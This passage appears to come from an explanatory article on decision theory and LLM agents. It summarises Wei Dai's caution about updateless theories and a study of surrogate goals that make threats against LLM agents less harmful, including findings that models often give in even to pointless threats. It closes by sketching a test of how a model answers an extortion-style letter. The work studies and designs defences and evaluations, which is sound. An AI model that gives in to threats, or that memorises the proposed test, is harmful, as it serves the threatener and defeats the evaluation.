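In a 2025 forum discussion, Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, advised caution about using such theories for real decisions. Dai was very unsure how to apply FDT or updateless choice in practice and did not endorse using either for the investment decision under discussion. Dai relied mostly on other views, including common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory based on CDT. Dai's best guess was that human decisions have very little logical correlation with one another, because people differ in values, intuitions and attitudes to risk. The only decisions that depend on the same reasoning as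 one's own might be those of one's copies in other possible universes.

Two copies of a language model are far more alike than two people are. But a high similarity score on a benchmark doesn't show that they would respond the same way to a demand for money.

### What models do when someone threatens them

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied responses to threats in order to make threats less harmful, not to find out which decision theory models follow. A surrogate goal is an extra aim that an owner gives an agent so that threats will target it instead of something the owner values. For example, the agent might care as much about a threatener burning $100 as about the threatener spending $100 on advertisements against its owner's business. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money, and if the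 agent refuses, the owner is unharmed.

They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and sampled each model's response to each scenario 20 times. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. Each scenario also had a pointless version, with a threat such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

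The two most successful methods made models respond to threats of burning money much as they responded to ordinary threats. One trained the model on examples. The other had it identify the surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation. Both worked far better than just telling the model about the surrogate goal. None of these methods would help with the termite letter, which contains no threat to redirect.

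The preliminary tests better show how models behave without such help. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models were often as likely to give in to pointless threats as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because threats that seem pointless in the training text usually turn out to have a point. They rewrote the models' instructions to produce more varied responses and to discourage giving in to pointless threats, so the rates in the main experiment don't show what the models would have done by default. The experiments also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4.

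None of these studies reports how a model responds to the termite letter. The models that name FDT as the correct theory ought to refuse, but a model that gives in to threats about pizza might pay almost anyone who asked. An experimenter would therefore need a second letter, identical except that its sender's forecasts are no better than chance. A model that acts on the evidence would pay only the accurate sender, while a merely compliant one would pay both. The test would also be better if the letter arrived in the inbox of a model managing a budget instead of being presented as a puzzle, since the model's training data may include the standard answers.
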